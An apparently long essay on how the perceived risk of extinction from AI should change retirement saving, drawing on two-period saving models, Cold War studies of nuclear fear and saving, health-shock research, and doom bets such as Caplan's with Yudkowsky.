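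The 40-year-old nurse with a 20% chance of extinction might also die of something else before she retires, so the figure for 0.8 is too high for her. If she would have a 90% chance of reaching retirement in a world without dangerous AI, she would save 47 in that world under the formula. Adding the extinction risk lowers her survival probability to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and her saving to 42. Pensions have always involved some risk of dying first, and at her odds AI increases that risk without changing the kind of decision she faces.

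The result also depends on how much a person minds being poor, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, halving someone's spending doubles the value to them of another dollar, while at 3 it multiplies that value by eight. A person at 3 has more reason to guard against being poor in old age, so at a survival probability of 0.5 she should save 44, compared with 33 for the logarithmic saver.

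Insurance can remove the extra impatience when people die separately. An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a sum now and pays the buyer for life. If half of a large group will die before retiring, the insurer can pay each survivor $2 for every $1 that person put in, because the survivors also receive the money paid in by those who died. Our worker with a survival probability of 0.5 could then pay in 33, spend 67 today, and have 67 to spend in retirement. Barro and Friedman show more generally that, with fairly priced annuities, an uncertain lifetime gives no reason to favour the present, because the survival probabilities that reduce the value of future spending also reduce its price.

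This arrangement doesn't work for extinction because either everyone dies or nobody does. If humanity survives, the insurer owes every customer $2 but has collected only $1 from each. No company has a reason to offer those terms, since it would profit only if its owners were dead. The nurse can buy an annuity that accounts for her chance of a heart attack, but she has to account for the risk from AI by adjusting how much she saves.

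### Testing the two rules

When only a few of the remaining cards can save a hand, a good card player "plays to their outs" and acts as though one of those cards is coming. A commenter in Annapurna's thread applies similar reasoning to AI, saying that someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, since in that case they have their whole life ahead of them. Someone replying to *Rational retirement plans* argues that even if AI has killed everyone in 99% of worlds 20 years from now, you will experience only the other 1%, and in many of those worlds you will want something to live on.

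The comment about the 20% is correct, but it doesn't settle how detailed or expensive the plan should be. The comment about the 99% is wrong, because people in the doomed worlds still live through the 20 years before the end. If they saved hard, they lived more modestly and got nothing for it. The nurse could ignore extinction when choosing between the bank and the banknotes because she had already put that money aside, but it matters when she decides how much to save.

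The proportional rule comes from *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025). A saver estimates the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time they plan to retire, and saves that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. The rule assumes that savings are worth nothing if AI either kills everyone or makes everyone rich, which is a large assumption about what money will buy. To test the arithmetic separately from that assumption, let *s* be the chance that the saver is alive and needs the money. The table shows the amount saved out of an income of 100.

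| Chance *s* | Best saving, logarithmic utility | Best saving, risk aversion of 3 | Planning only for survival | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 44 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 37 | 50 | 10 |

In every row below the first, planning only for survival leads to saving too much, and following the proportional rule leads to saving too little. Denkenberger offered the rule as a simple heuristic in a draft post, but said his own calculations pointed to saving somewhat more.

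The size of these mistakes matters more than their direction. We can measure each one by the pay cut that would do equal harm to someone who saves the right amount. With logarithmic utility and a 0.8 chance of survival, planning only for survival and the proportional rule are each as bad as a pay cut of about 0.5%, which is hardly worth the effort of avoiding. At a 0.5 chance, the equivalent pay cut is 5.5% for planning only for survival and 1.7% for the proportional rule. At 0.2, it is over 21% for the first and about 2% for the second.

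On those figures the proportional rule looks better, but it is worse for someone who minds poverty more. With a risk aversion of 3 and a 0.5 chance of survival, planning only for survival is as bad as a 2% pay cut. The proportional rule is as bad as a 23% pay cut, because it leaves the survivor with 25 to live on instead of the 44 that the best plan would leave. Someone who doesn't know which description fits them is safer saving too much than too little, unless they think survival is very unlikely.

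lexande, a LessWrong user, worked through a similar case with more realistic numbers. Alice has $5 million in savings and expected income, and plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years. She then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If interest rates are zero, one option is to spend $550,000 a year until then and, if she survives, $50,000 a year afterwards. This turns out to be worse than carrying on as before, with an expected utility of 79.4 units against 82.5. Her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, which scores 82.9.

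lexande calls the improvement tiny and concludes that only great confidence in very short timelines would justify giving up steady spending. The conclusion is a little too strong. The gain looks small next to 82.5 partly because of where lexande placed the zero of the scale, at an income of $100 a year. In money, the best plan is as good for Alice as spending about 3% more in every year of her life, or roughly $3,000 a year. It also has her spending 82% more than before in the first five years. The calculation does show that she loses little by changing nothing, and that a five-year spree would leave her worse off than ignoring the news.

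### Can it be right to save nothing?

In the two-period model, nobody should stop saving completely, however small their chance of survival, because with logarithmic utility the first dollar in retirement is infinitely valuable to someone with no other money. But real retirees usually have something else to live on. The average American retiree gets $2,095 a month from Social Security, a figure Tiarsmith (2026) uses in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* to warn readers against copying Soares. That is about $25,000 a year, or 40% of a salary of $63,000.

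Let *b* be the income a person will have in retirement without saving. The balance between today and old age becomes *b* + *x* = *s*(100 − *x*), and the best amount to save is

*x* = (100*s* − *b*)/(1 + *s*)

With *b* at 40, someone certain to live should save 30. The best amount falls to 22 at a survival probability of 0.8, about 7 at 0.5, and nothing at 0.4 or below. A public pension can therefore make it reasonable to stop saving entirely. With these numbers, a worker who followed the proportional rule would now save too much rather than too little. At 0.5 they would save 15, about twice the best amount.

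By this formula, Soares's decision looks fairly consistent with his beliefs. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade, so his survival probability is below 0.5 before counting any later danger. If each of the next two decades were as dangerous as the first, the chance of getting through all three would be at most one in eight. He also has his old 401(k), which increases *b*. Someone with those beliefs, some retirement income already secured and an ordinary dislike of poverty has little reason to save more. The weak point is the forecast, and Soares's example doesn't support stopping for a reader who puts extinction at 20%, as the nurse does. By the same formula, she should still save about three quarters of the usual amount.

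The public pension may also be smaller than the saver expects in a future where she needs it. A commentary published by TribLive considers what would happen if AI did little for productivity. In that scenario, the data centres don't pay off, the stock market falls and stays down for years, and the government has less tax revenue to cover its debts and pension promises. If cuts reduced the pension *b* from 40 to 30, a person with a survival probability of 0.5 should save 13 instead of 7.

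### Matching and early withdrawal

The model also leaves out the rules of retirement accounts, most of which favour contributing in the United States. Many employers match a worker's contributions up to a limit, and Tiarsmith says that a person who doesn't save loses more than just the match. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar the worker pays in, each dollar she gives up today becomes two in retirement. With *b* at 40, the survival probability at which she should save nothing then falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

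The money is also easier to withdraw than many people assume. The usual penalty for withdrawing it before age 59½ is 10%, on top of income tax. Mowshowitz calls that modest and says that in an emergency an American could empty an account in about a week. Suppose the nurse contributes $1,000 of her pay and her employer adds $500. If she withdraws the whole $1,500 early, she pays a $150 penalty and keeps $1,350, compared with $1,000 if she had taken her contribution as salary, both before income tax. The match puts her ahead even in the extinction future, provided she has a few years to withdraw the money and spend it. Contributing is therefore close to a dominant choice, but some plans don't let people withdraw while they still work for the employer, some take back the employer's share from anyone who leaves too soon, and extinction could come without warning, before she has withdrawn the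 money.

Without an employer match, the advantage is smaller. Mowshowitz adds that after not that many years the tax savings are worth more than the penalty, but how many depends on what the saver would otherwise do with the money. Suppose the nurse pays income tax at 24% and her investments grow by 7% a year. If she puts $1,000 of her salary into the account and cashes it in early, she keeps 66% of its value after tax and the penalty. If she takes the $1,000 as salary, she has $760 left to invest. The retirement account comes out ahead after about nine years if she owes 24% tax on her returns every year, or after about 31 years if she buys shares that pay no dividends and owes 15% on the profit only when she sells. But if she cashes in the retirement account during a year out of work, when her tax rate has dropped to 12%, she keeps 78% and is ahead from the start.

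Anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years and has no employer match therefore has a reason to keep new savings in an ordinary account. This only helps them decide where to put the money, and they still have to decide how much to save.

### Waiting to see

People can also revise how much they save as they learn more, which can strengthen the case for not saving now. Suppose a working life has two halves, with an income of 100 in each, followed by a retirement as long as one half. There is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the first half, and anyone who survives that point knows the danger is over. Without the danger, a worker with logarithmic utility should spend 67 in each of the three periods, which means saving 33 in the first. Given the danger, though, she should save nothing in the first period. If she survives, she can split her second income equally, spending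 50 during the rest of her career and 50 in retirement.

Waiting is attractive in that example partly because the worker can still earn as much as before once the danger has passed. That might not be true if AI has taken over her kind of work in the meantime. She is also fairly relaxed about a permanent drop in her living standard from 100 to 50, and a real worker may not be. With a risk aversion of 3, she should save 23 in the first period, about two thirds of the normal amount.

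Most importantly, this assumes that she gets a clear signal that she is safe. Soares has not paid into a retirement account for ten years, and he now thinks it more likely than not that less than another ten remain. A saver who waits for a signal that never comes can reach 60 having put off the decision every year. She would do better to decide in advance what would make her start saving again, such as reaching a date by which she expected something to have happened.

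Starting late is also expensive. If the nurse saves $5,000 a year from age 40 to 67 and earns 5% a year after inflation, she will have about $273,000. If she waits until she is 50, she will have about $129,000, less than half as much, and to catch up she would have to save over $10,500 a year. If she keeps saving and then sees the danger grow, she can adjust more easily by stopping her contributions and spending some of what she has. But she can't get back the years in which she could have spent the money, which is a real loss if she wants to travel while she is still fit enough.

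### Growing old without savings

How to weigh these mistakes depends on what living on the public pension alone would be like. An 80-year-old who finds that $25,000 a year isn't enough has few ways to earn more, and may need to pay for care. Her children may have to make up the difference, and the formulas don't count the effect on them. Mowshowitz also says that being ready for a normal future matters to the people who love you. By contrast, someone who saved for a retirement that never came has lost some dinners and holidays, and perhaps a few years of working shorter hours.

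The formulas already account for the hardship of an impoverished old age by giving an extra dollar more value when a person has little, so treating any chance of that hardship as decisive would count it twice. But people differ in how much hardship they could bear, enough to change the decision. Suppose two workers each expect a public pension of 40 and put their chance of living to retirement at 30%. The one with logarithmic utility should save nothing. The one with a risk aversion of 3 should save 16, a little over half of what she would save if she were certain to live, and she should save nothing only if her chance of survival were below about 6%.

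## Saving under the nuclear threat: what people did when they feared the end

The saving formula predicts that people save less if they doubt they will live to retirement. Daniel Ellsberg and Alain Enthoven did so at RAND, but two young nuclear strategists are a poor guide to how other people behave. During the Cold War, whole populations lived under a threat that, like extinction from AI, could kill savers and their heirs on the same day. Economists have used the period to test whether fear of nuclear war makes people save less, but data on saving can't show whether saving less was wise.

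### The Doomsday Clock and American saving

In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod compared the US private saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has printed since 1947. The magazine's editorial board moves the clock's hands towards midnight when it thinks nuclear war has become more likely. The hands stood at two minutes to midnight for most of the 1950s, after both superpowers had developed the hydrogen bomb, and at twelve minutes in the mid-1960s and again in the early 1970s.

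Polls gave Slemrod reason to think that the fear was widespread. In 1963, 89% of Americans put their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50-50 or worse, and in 1981, 76% thought a war was likely within a few years. Using annual figures for 1948 to 1979, he estimated an equation of this form:

saving rate = constant + *a* × income + *b* × last year's income + *c* × wealth + *d* × unemployment + *e* × clock + *f* × last year's clock

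The clock is measured in minutes to midnight, and the other quantities are in logarithms. Including income, wealth and unemployment makes it less likely that a change in saving caused by a boom or a recession will be attributed to the clock. The estimates of *e* and *f* were −0.0005 and 0.0022, so each extra minute to midnight went with a saving rate about 0.17 percentage points higher. Moving the clock across its full range, from twelve minutes to two, went with a fall of 1.7 points, or about a sixth of the average saving rate of 10.2%.

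Slemrod tested whether so large a response was plausible using a two-period model much like the one for the retirement account, with periods of about 30 years. He calculated how far saving would fall if people came to believe that nuclear war was more likely before the second period began. The table gives the predicted fall in percentage points. A risk aversion of 1 is again the logarithmic case.

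| Rise in the perceived 30-year risk | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 points | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 points | 6.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

A fall of 1.7 points is about what the model predicts if perceived risk rose by five or six points among savers with logarithmic utility, or by nine among those with a risk aversion of 2. Both are plausible differences in perceived risk between the hydrogen-bomb years and the thaw that followed.

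Slemrod had 32 years of data, but the editors changed the clock's setting only eight times. He was therefore comparing a few long eras, and any other difference between the 1950s and the mid-1960s could be the true cause of the change in saving. Two series that both drift slowly can also look related by chance, and his equations showed a warning sign of this, since years in which people saved more than predicted tended to follow one another. Correcting for it barely changed the estimates, though one no longer passed the usual 95% test of significance. When he added defence spending, the tax rate on capital, and the share of adults in their main saving years, the link with nuclear fear held in three of his four equations. He left out the return that savers could earn after tax and inflation, because he thought nobody could measure it accurately. This is a serious gap because the period includes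 the inflation of the 1970s.

The clock is also a rough measure of what the public feared. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 through 1962, even during the Cuban missile crisis. Slemrod argues that a more sensitive measure would have shown a stronger effect, which is right if the clock's errors are random. He also tried a second measure, which multiplied the clock's nearness to midnight by the size of the Soviet arsenal. For a move from nine minutes to four, the clock alone implies a fall in saving of about 0.8 points, but the second measure, using the 1979 arsenal, implies a fall of 3.9 points. The study is therefore better evidence that fear lowered saving than of how much saving fell.

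The published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), adds an index of press coverage of nuclear war and reaches the same result. Slemrod said in both versions that he didn't consider the evidence conclusive.

### Fearful countries and thrifty ones

Comparing countries avoids the problem of the slow-moving clock. Gallup's affiliates asked people around the world to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. For *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1988), Slemrod took the share in each country who answered 5 or more, leaving out people with no opinion, and compared it with net private saving in twenty rich countries from 1981 to 1984. These are the figures for the six largest:

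| Country | Share who put the chance of world war at 50% or more | Net private saving rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| France | 42.2% | 9.8% |
| Japan | 38.0% | 19.3% |
| West Germany | 33.8% | 11.7% |
| United Kingdom | 31.7% | 11.4% |
| Italy | 28.4% | 19.5% |

Across all twenty countries, a country where ten more people in every hundred expected war had a saving rate about 2.5 percentage points lower. The gap grew to 4.1 points once Slemrod allowed for income growth, the shares of old and young people, public pensions and how many older men still worked. The published version (Slemrod 1990) covers nineteen countries and gives the same 4.1-point gap.

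Estimating seven numbers from twenty countries leaves a lot to chance. Slemrod gave large countries more weight because their averages are more reliable, which is reasonable. When every country counts equally, the estimate falls to 2.2 points and is too uncertain to rule out no effect. It does hold without the United States, the most fearful of the twenty countries. Japan fits less well than it first appears. Slemrod points out that Japan, known for its high saving, was near the bottom of the fear table in 1986, at 15%, but in the 1981–84 figures he used for the estimate, it was the sixth most fearful country.

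Countries also differ in how easily people can borrow, how they pay for university and what support they expect from their families in old age. Any of these might affect saving, and some might be correlated with fear of war.

Later US saving rates provide a check on the size of the effect. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, and by 1989 only 29% did. If a ten-point fall in that share raised saving by 4.1 points, the US rate should have risen by over nine points and roughly doubled. Instead, American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Easier credit and rising share prices may have masked a smaller effect of fear, but they are unlikely to have masked one of nine points.

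### Asking the savers

National averages can't show whether the frightened people were the ones who saved less. Slemrod reports that Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, and Miles Lackey looked at several advanced countries in 1985 and found no consistent link between fear of war and national saving. But among individual Americans who saved anything, they found that those who feared nuclear war more saved less.

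Earlier evidence supported the idea that fear of nuclear war reduces saving, "but not conclusively", according to Russett and Slemrod's grant summary on Grantome. Nobody had designed a survey to test the idea, so they questioned Americans by telephone in April and October 1990. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. These people also planned to save less, relative to what they were already saving. The link held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 1993.

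This is the best of the nuclear evidence because it links people's fear to their own finances. But the researchers didn't vary how afraid people were, so other things could explain the link. Someone gloomy about the world may also be gloomy about investments, or may have had a bad year, and a telephone survey can measure only some of that.

A year later Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, re-examined the national figures using a newly assembled series of public opinion polls as well as the clock. They found that expecting war had a significant negative effect on saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993. Using polls addresses the complaint that the clock reflects the views of a magazine's editors. The study still relies on a single country's history, though, and the pattern doesn't hold for the whole period.

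### Threats to one person's life

Medicine has produced better tests, because a new treatment or a genetic result can change how long someone expects to live for reasons unrelated to their character or finances. AIDS had been killing many adults in Malawi when, in 2003, the country began providing free antiretroviral drugs through existing clinics. Baranov and Kohler (2017), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi*, compared households at different distances from a clinic, before and after the drugs arrived. Households near and far had been similar beforehand, so those further away show roughly what would have happened to the nearer ones without treatment nearby.

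Halving the distance to a clinic, about 6 kilometres for the average person, raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points. Families also spent about $2.50 more on each child's education, equal to 2% of annual earnings, and their children got 0.3 more years of schooling. The effects were about as large among people who didn't have HIV, so better health among patients can't be the main explanation. People without HIV had also come to expect longer lives, because the drugs made a future infection far less deadly. Baranov and Kohler estimate that each extra year of life expectancy raised the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points, but they can't rule out that relief from stress also played a part.

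We can apply that figure, very roughly, to the nurse. Suppose extinction would take 27 years from her life. A 20% chance of extinction then lowers her life expectancy by 5.4 years and her saving rate by about one percentage point. If she now saves 10% of her pay, she would save a tenth less. The saving formula gave a similar cut when we added the AI risk to her ordinary chance of dying before retirement. The agreement is partly luck, because a subsistence farmer in Malawi and an American nurse save for different purposes.

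Studies of illness in richer countries have mostly found the same pattern. Kárpáti (2022), in *Household Finance and Life-Cycle Economic Decisions under the Shadow of Cancer*, followed people who took a genetic test for a hereditary cancer syndrome. Chance decides who in an affected family carries the gene, so the test works almost like an experiment. People who tested positive saved less of their income, worked less and chose safer investments. Over the next 15 years they accumulated less wealth than people who tested negative, with an average gap of about 1.25 years of income, according to Teles Morais's (2022) discussion of the study. Teles Morais calls it an almost perfect natural experiment but doubts that its results apply to everyone, since people with cancer in the family may already think differently about risk. Teles Morais also asks why the results change so much depending on how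 extreme values are treated.

But illness reduces earnings as well as shortening life, so patients may save less whatever they think about the future. *Cancer and Portfolio Choice*, a study of Norwegian records, tries to separate the two effects. Patients were more likely to leave the stock market if their type of cancer was expected to shorten life more, and also if it reduced their income more.

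In Swedish data, Fernström (2018) found that young, rich and healthy people ran down their savings after a health shock reduced their chance of survival, but parents did not. A likely reason is that parents were also saving for their children. Extinction would remove that reason to save, because the children would die too. Parents who would keep saving after a cancer diagnosis might therefore save less if they believed AI would cause extinction, so studies of illness could understate how much that belief reduces saving.

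Huntington's disease most closely resembles a long-term threat facing a young person. It is an incurable inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same odds and found that those who carried the mutation completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10% lower college attendance.

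But most of the response depends on people accepting the bad news. An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2011), found that people at risk who had not taken the test were too optimistic about their chances. They made decisions about saving, work and children as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behaved quite differently. The researchers explain this with a model in which people get some happiness from expecting a good future and accept somewhat worse decisions in return. Someone who reads that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might likewise carry on as before. If so, their pension contributions would not show that they had considered the risk and rejected it.

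### Sensible responses to mistaken beliefs

Slemrod thought it would be rational to save less under a nuclear threat, which follows from the saving formula if people's estimates of the danger were reasonable. No nuclear war came, so anyone who had saved less was poorer in old age. That alone doesn't show they were wrong, just as an undamaged house doesn't show that its owner wasted money on fire insurance. They were wrong only if they overestimated the risk at the time, and nobody knows what the risk was.

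We know the odds of ordinary deaths, and young people often overestimate them. A 28-year-old American man has a 99.4% chance of living another five years, but men of that age put it at 92.8% in a survey for the working paper of *YOLO*, by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle. They thought they were twelve times as likely to die as they were. This unjustified fear is comparable in size to Evan Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. In the published version, Heimer and colleagues (2019) put such beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving and found that young people save 26% less than they would with accurate beliefs. The model also matched actual spending much better than one with the true death rates. Old people instead overestimate their chances of survival. A 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 puts it at 82.4%, and retirees spend their savings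 too slowly.

*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster who had announced that the end of the world would begin on 21 May 2011. In the weeks before, the researchers offered them a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum four weeks later, after the date had passed. Nearly all of them preferred the $5 to any amount up to $500. Members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who share much of the theology but not the date, showed only ordinary impatience. The followers were wrong about the prophecy, but taking the $5 was consistent with their certainty that money would soon be worthless. Some told the researchers that they were making similar decisions outside the experiment.

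People may also respond to a survivable danger as if it were a fatal one. Someone who has lived through an earthquake has good reason to save for the next one, but may also be tempted to enjoy life while it lasts. *Living like there's no tomorrow* (Filipski, Jin and colleagues, 2019) examined both tendencies among households in the Chinese province of Sichuan. Those closer to the epicentre of a major earthquake saved less, drank more and played more mahjong, according to a summary by IFPRI, a food policy research institute. This left them with less money for the next disaster. A person frightened by AI could make the same mistake by spending their reserves because they fear extinction, even though the possibility of a disaster they survive is a good reason to keep some.

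### Fear of AI

There is no good evidence yet on whether fear of extinction from AI changes how much people save. Apart from attempts to infer that fear from market interest rates, the evidence is anecdotal, such as Nate Soares's 401(k) and threads on LessWrong. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 are about jobs rather than extinction.

The nearest study is from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, carried out in December 2024 and again a year later. In the second round, about 10% of respondents feared losing their own job to AI, and 60% expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that these fears affected what households expected to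 save in the coming year and that more workers expected to save less. Worries about the cost of living may have added to the effect. The survey records what people expected to save, which may differ from what they actually saved.

Other surveys measure worry but not saving. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In a survey by the pension company TIAA, described in Fore's *Gen Z is already the most anxious generation about AI* (2026), 51% of the youngest workers said AI threatened their ability to save for retirement, though someone who believes that could respond by saving more.

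An experiment could in principle do better by giving some people a more alarming forecast than others and tracking their saving, but only if the forecast changes what they believe. In March 2024 researchers told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that beliefs about automation were "stubborn", according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Research on HIV has run into the same difficulty. Baranov and Kohler describe a study by Rebecca Thornton in which people learned whether they were infected. The news changed their beliefs only briefly, so the study couldn't show how a lasting change would affect saving.

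Even a real effect might be too small to notice. In Slemrod's model, someone who goes from expecting no risk of extinction to expecting a 5% risk over 30 years, the median figure among AI researchers, cuts their saving rate by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. A pay rise or a new boiler could easily change that rate by more. To detect the effect, researchers would have to follow many people for years and ask separately about extinction and losing work. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to save less, while someone who expects to survive but lose their job has a reason to save more. A survey that asked only how worried people were about AI would mix the two groups, and could find no change in saving even if both had responded.

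## The bet on the end of the world: moving money out of the futures where you survive

Someone who expects extinction can stop saving, but to spend even more now they need money they haven't earned yet. One way to get it is to bet. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people predicting that AI will kill everyone. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

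Caplan (2017) published the bet's terms, which Yudkowsky had written. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, however badly things have gone otherwise. If Caplan dies before the bet is settled, his heirs can collect. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. He says he would have offered the same odds against the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

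### Why the optimist pays first

In most bets, the loser pays once the result is known. Suppose Caplan had instead promised Yudkowsky $1 million if AI killed everyone, and Yudkowsky had promised $1 if it didn't. Yudkowsky would gain nothing from extinction, since nobody would be left to pay him or to spend the money, and he would be $1 poorer in every other future. The bet doesn't change the chance of extinction, so by dominance he should refuse it, however sure he is of extinction. An insurance policy or a prediction market that paid out after extinction would have the same flaw. Money can help someone who expects extinction only if it arrives beforehand, so the optimist has to pay first.

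People who disagree about futures other than the end of the world can make an ordinary bet, in which the loser pays once the outcome is known. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They break even on average if the chance of that is 20%, and the losers should still be alive to pay them. Even a bet on economic disaster can be settled afterward. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky stands to win $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044.

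### The break-even belief

Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world before 2030, and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. By the repayment date, $100 invested in 2017 would have grown to 100 × (1 + *r*)¹³, and Yudkowsky expects to pay back (1 − *p*) × 200 on average. The two are equal when

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

At a real interest rate of zero, Yudkowsky breaks even if he puts the chance of extinction at 50%. At 2%, he breaks even at about 35%, because he can earn interest on the $100. At 5.5%, he breaks even with no chance of extinction, because the $100 would double in 13 years. Caplan therefore regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

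The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Financially, the two are almost the same, and Caplan, like any lender, has to consider whether the borrower will repay. Even if he thinks extinction is impossible, he needs to be about 65% sure of getting his $200 to do better than a safe investment at 2%. Another commenter thought the bet's value depended more on whether the two men would remember to settle in 2030 than on whether the world would end.

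The bet is also weak evidence of what either man believes. Yudkowsky told readers that it didn't necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he jokingly asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world. Caplan could have expected to profit even if he thought extinction was 30% likely. Someone who shared the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% should also have been happy to take Caplan's side.

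In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. With less than four years to run and a real interest rate of 2%, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of the world ending before then is about 46%. If the danger is the same every year, that means a risk of over 14% a year, compared with about 3% a year for Yudkowsky to break even on his bet.

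Both bets also leave the pessimist owing money in futures where they might need it. After an engineered pandemic that left survivors, Colbourn would still owe the $500, perhaps without a job or a working bank. This is the opposite of a hedge, which pays most when money is needed most. It hardly matters for a few hundred dollars, but it would matter a great deal for a loan the size of a mortgage.

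### Borrowing against doom

Caplan has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. A bank loan works like his bet, with the bank as the optimist who pays first. The table shows how likely extinction within ten years has to be for a ten-year loan to break even, assuming the borrower repays everything at the end and values a dollar today the same as a dollar in ten years.

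| Yearly interest above inflation | Chance of extinction at which the loan breaks even |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 84% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% shouldn't take any of these loans. Soares, who puts it at a little over 50%, could gain from the loan at 5% interest but not from the one at 10%.

A large loan isn't worth taking just because it breaks even in dollars, since repayments hurt more as they eat further into a person's living standard. Take a worker who earns 100 in each of two periods and has a 50% chance of living into the second. With logarithmic utility and an interest-free loan, she should borrow 33, which benefits her as much as a pay rise of about 6%. If she has to repay $1.50 for every dollar, she should borrow only 11, and the benefit falls to less than that of a 1% pay rise. With a risk aversion of 3,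 she should borrow about 4 on the same terms. Caplan is right that such a person has a reason to borrow, but that doesn't mean she should borrow "massively".

Mowshowitz advises people worried about AI not to take on debt, except for a mortgage. Anyone who borrows money due in 2033 and intends to repay it if the world is still here has to start preparing now, which leaves little extra to spend. Most people can borrow only a limited amount on good terms, and they may want that credit later. He also thinks a borrower needs to be very confident that the end is near and have a good use for the money. Spending it on slightly nicer holidays gains the borrower little. Someone who could use it to make extinction less likely might gain a lot, but Mowshowitz doubts that many people can.

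Timing is a problem even for someone certain of doom. Mowshowitz describes Yudkowsky's view in 2023 as roughly that human-level AI could come very soon, seemed inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapsed, and would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose extinction is certain by 2050 and equally likely in each of the 27 years from 2023. Someone who took out a ten-year loan in 2023 would still have a 63% chance of living to repay it. On average, they would come out ahead only if the interest rate was less than about 4.7 percentage points above inflation, which rules out most credit cards.

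A mortgage is different because the borrower gets a house to live in and often pays a lower interest rate than on other loans. Mowshowitz also sees some value in fixing a low rate for a long time if the world is about to become very strange. That is a reasonable bonus for someone who wanted to buy a house anyway, but they still run the usual risk of losing their income and then the house.

### Shorting the market

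The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people who expect an AI catastrophe should bet against the stock market. They could short shares, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. They could also buy put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price even if the market has crashed. The blog Strange Loop Canon considers two common replies. Some people say they did act on their beliefs by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but this is a bet that AI will be important rather than deadly. Others say nobody can bet on a catastrophe that arrives without warning.

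The blog objects that the second reply assumes nobody else will be persuaded in time. If more investors came to share the fear, prices would fall before anyone died, and the early pessimist would have money and some time to spend it. Investors can also turn against AI over much smaller risks than extinction. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that AI shares fell after the US midterm elections in November 2026 as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres.

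But someone who shorts AI shares can run out of money before the crash. The companies might become far more valuable as their systems improve, right until the disaster, and a short seller loses more as the price rises. Put options limit the loss to what the buyer paid, but they expire and have to be replaced. Suppose the nurse spends $1,000 a year on options that would pay her $20,000 in an AI crash. She breaks even on average if there is a 5% chance each year of a crash that leaves her time to enjoy the money. Sudden extinction doesn't count towards that 5%, so someone who expects it should not buy the options. The blog's author was at first sceptical of this excuse but came to accept it, at least for people who can't say what will happen or when.

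### If you expect doom, why do you save?

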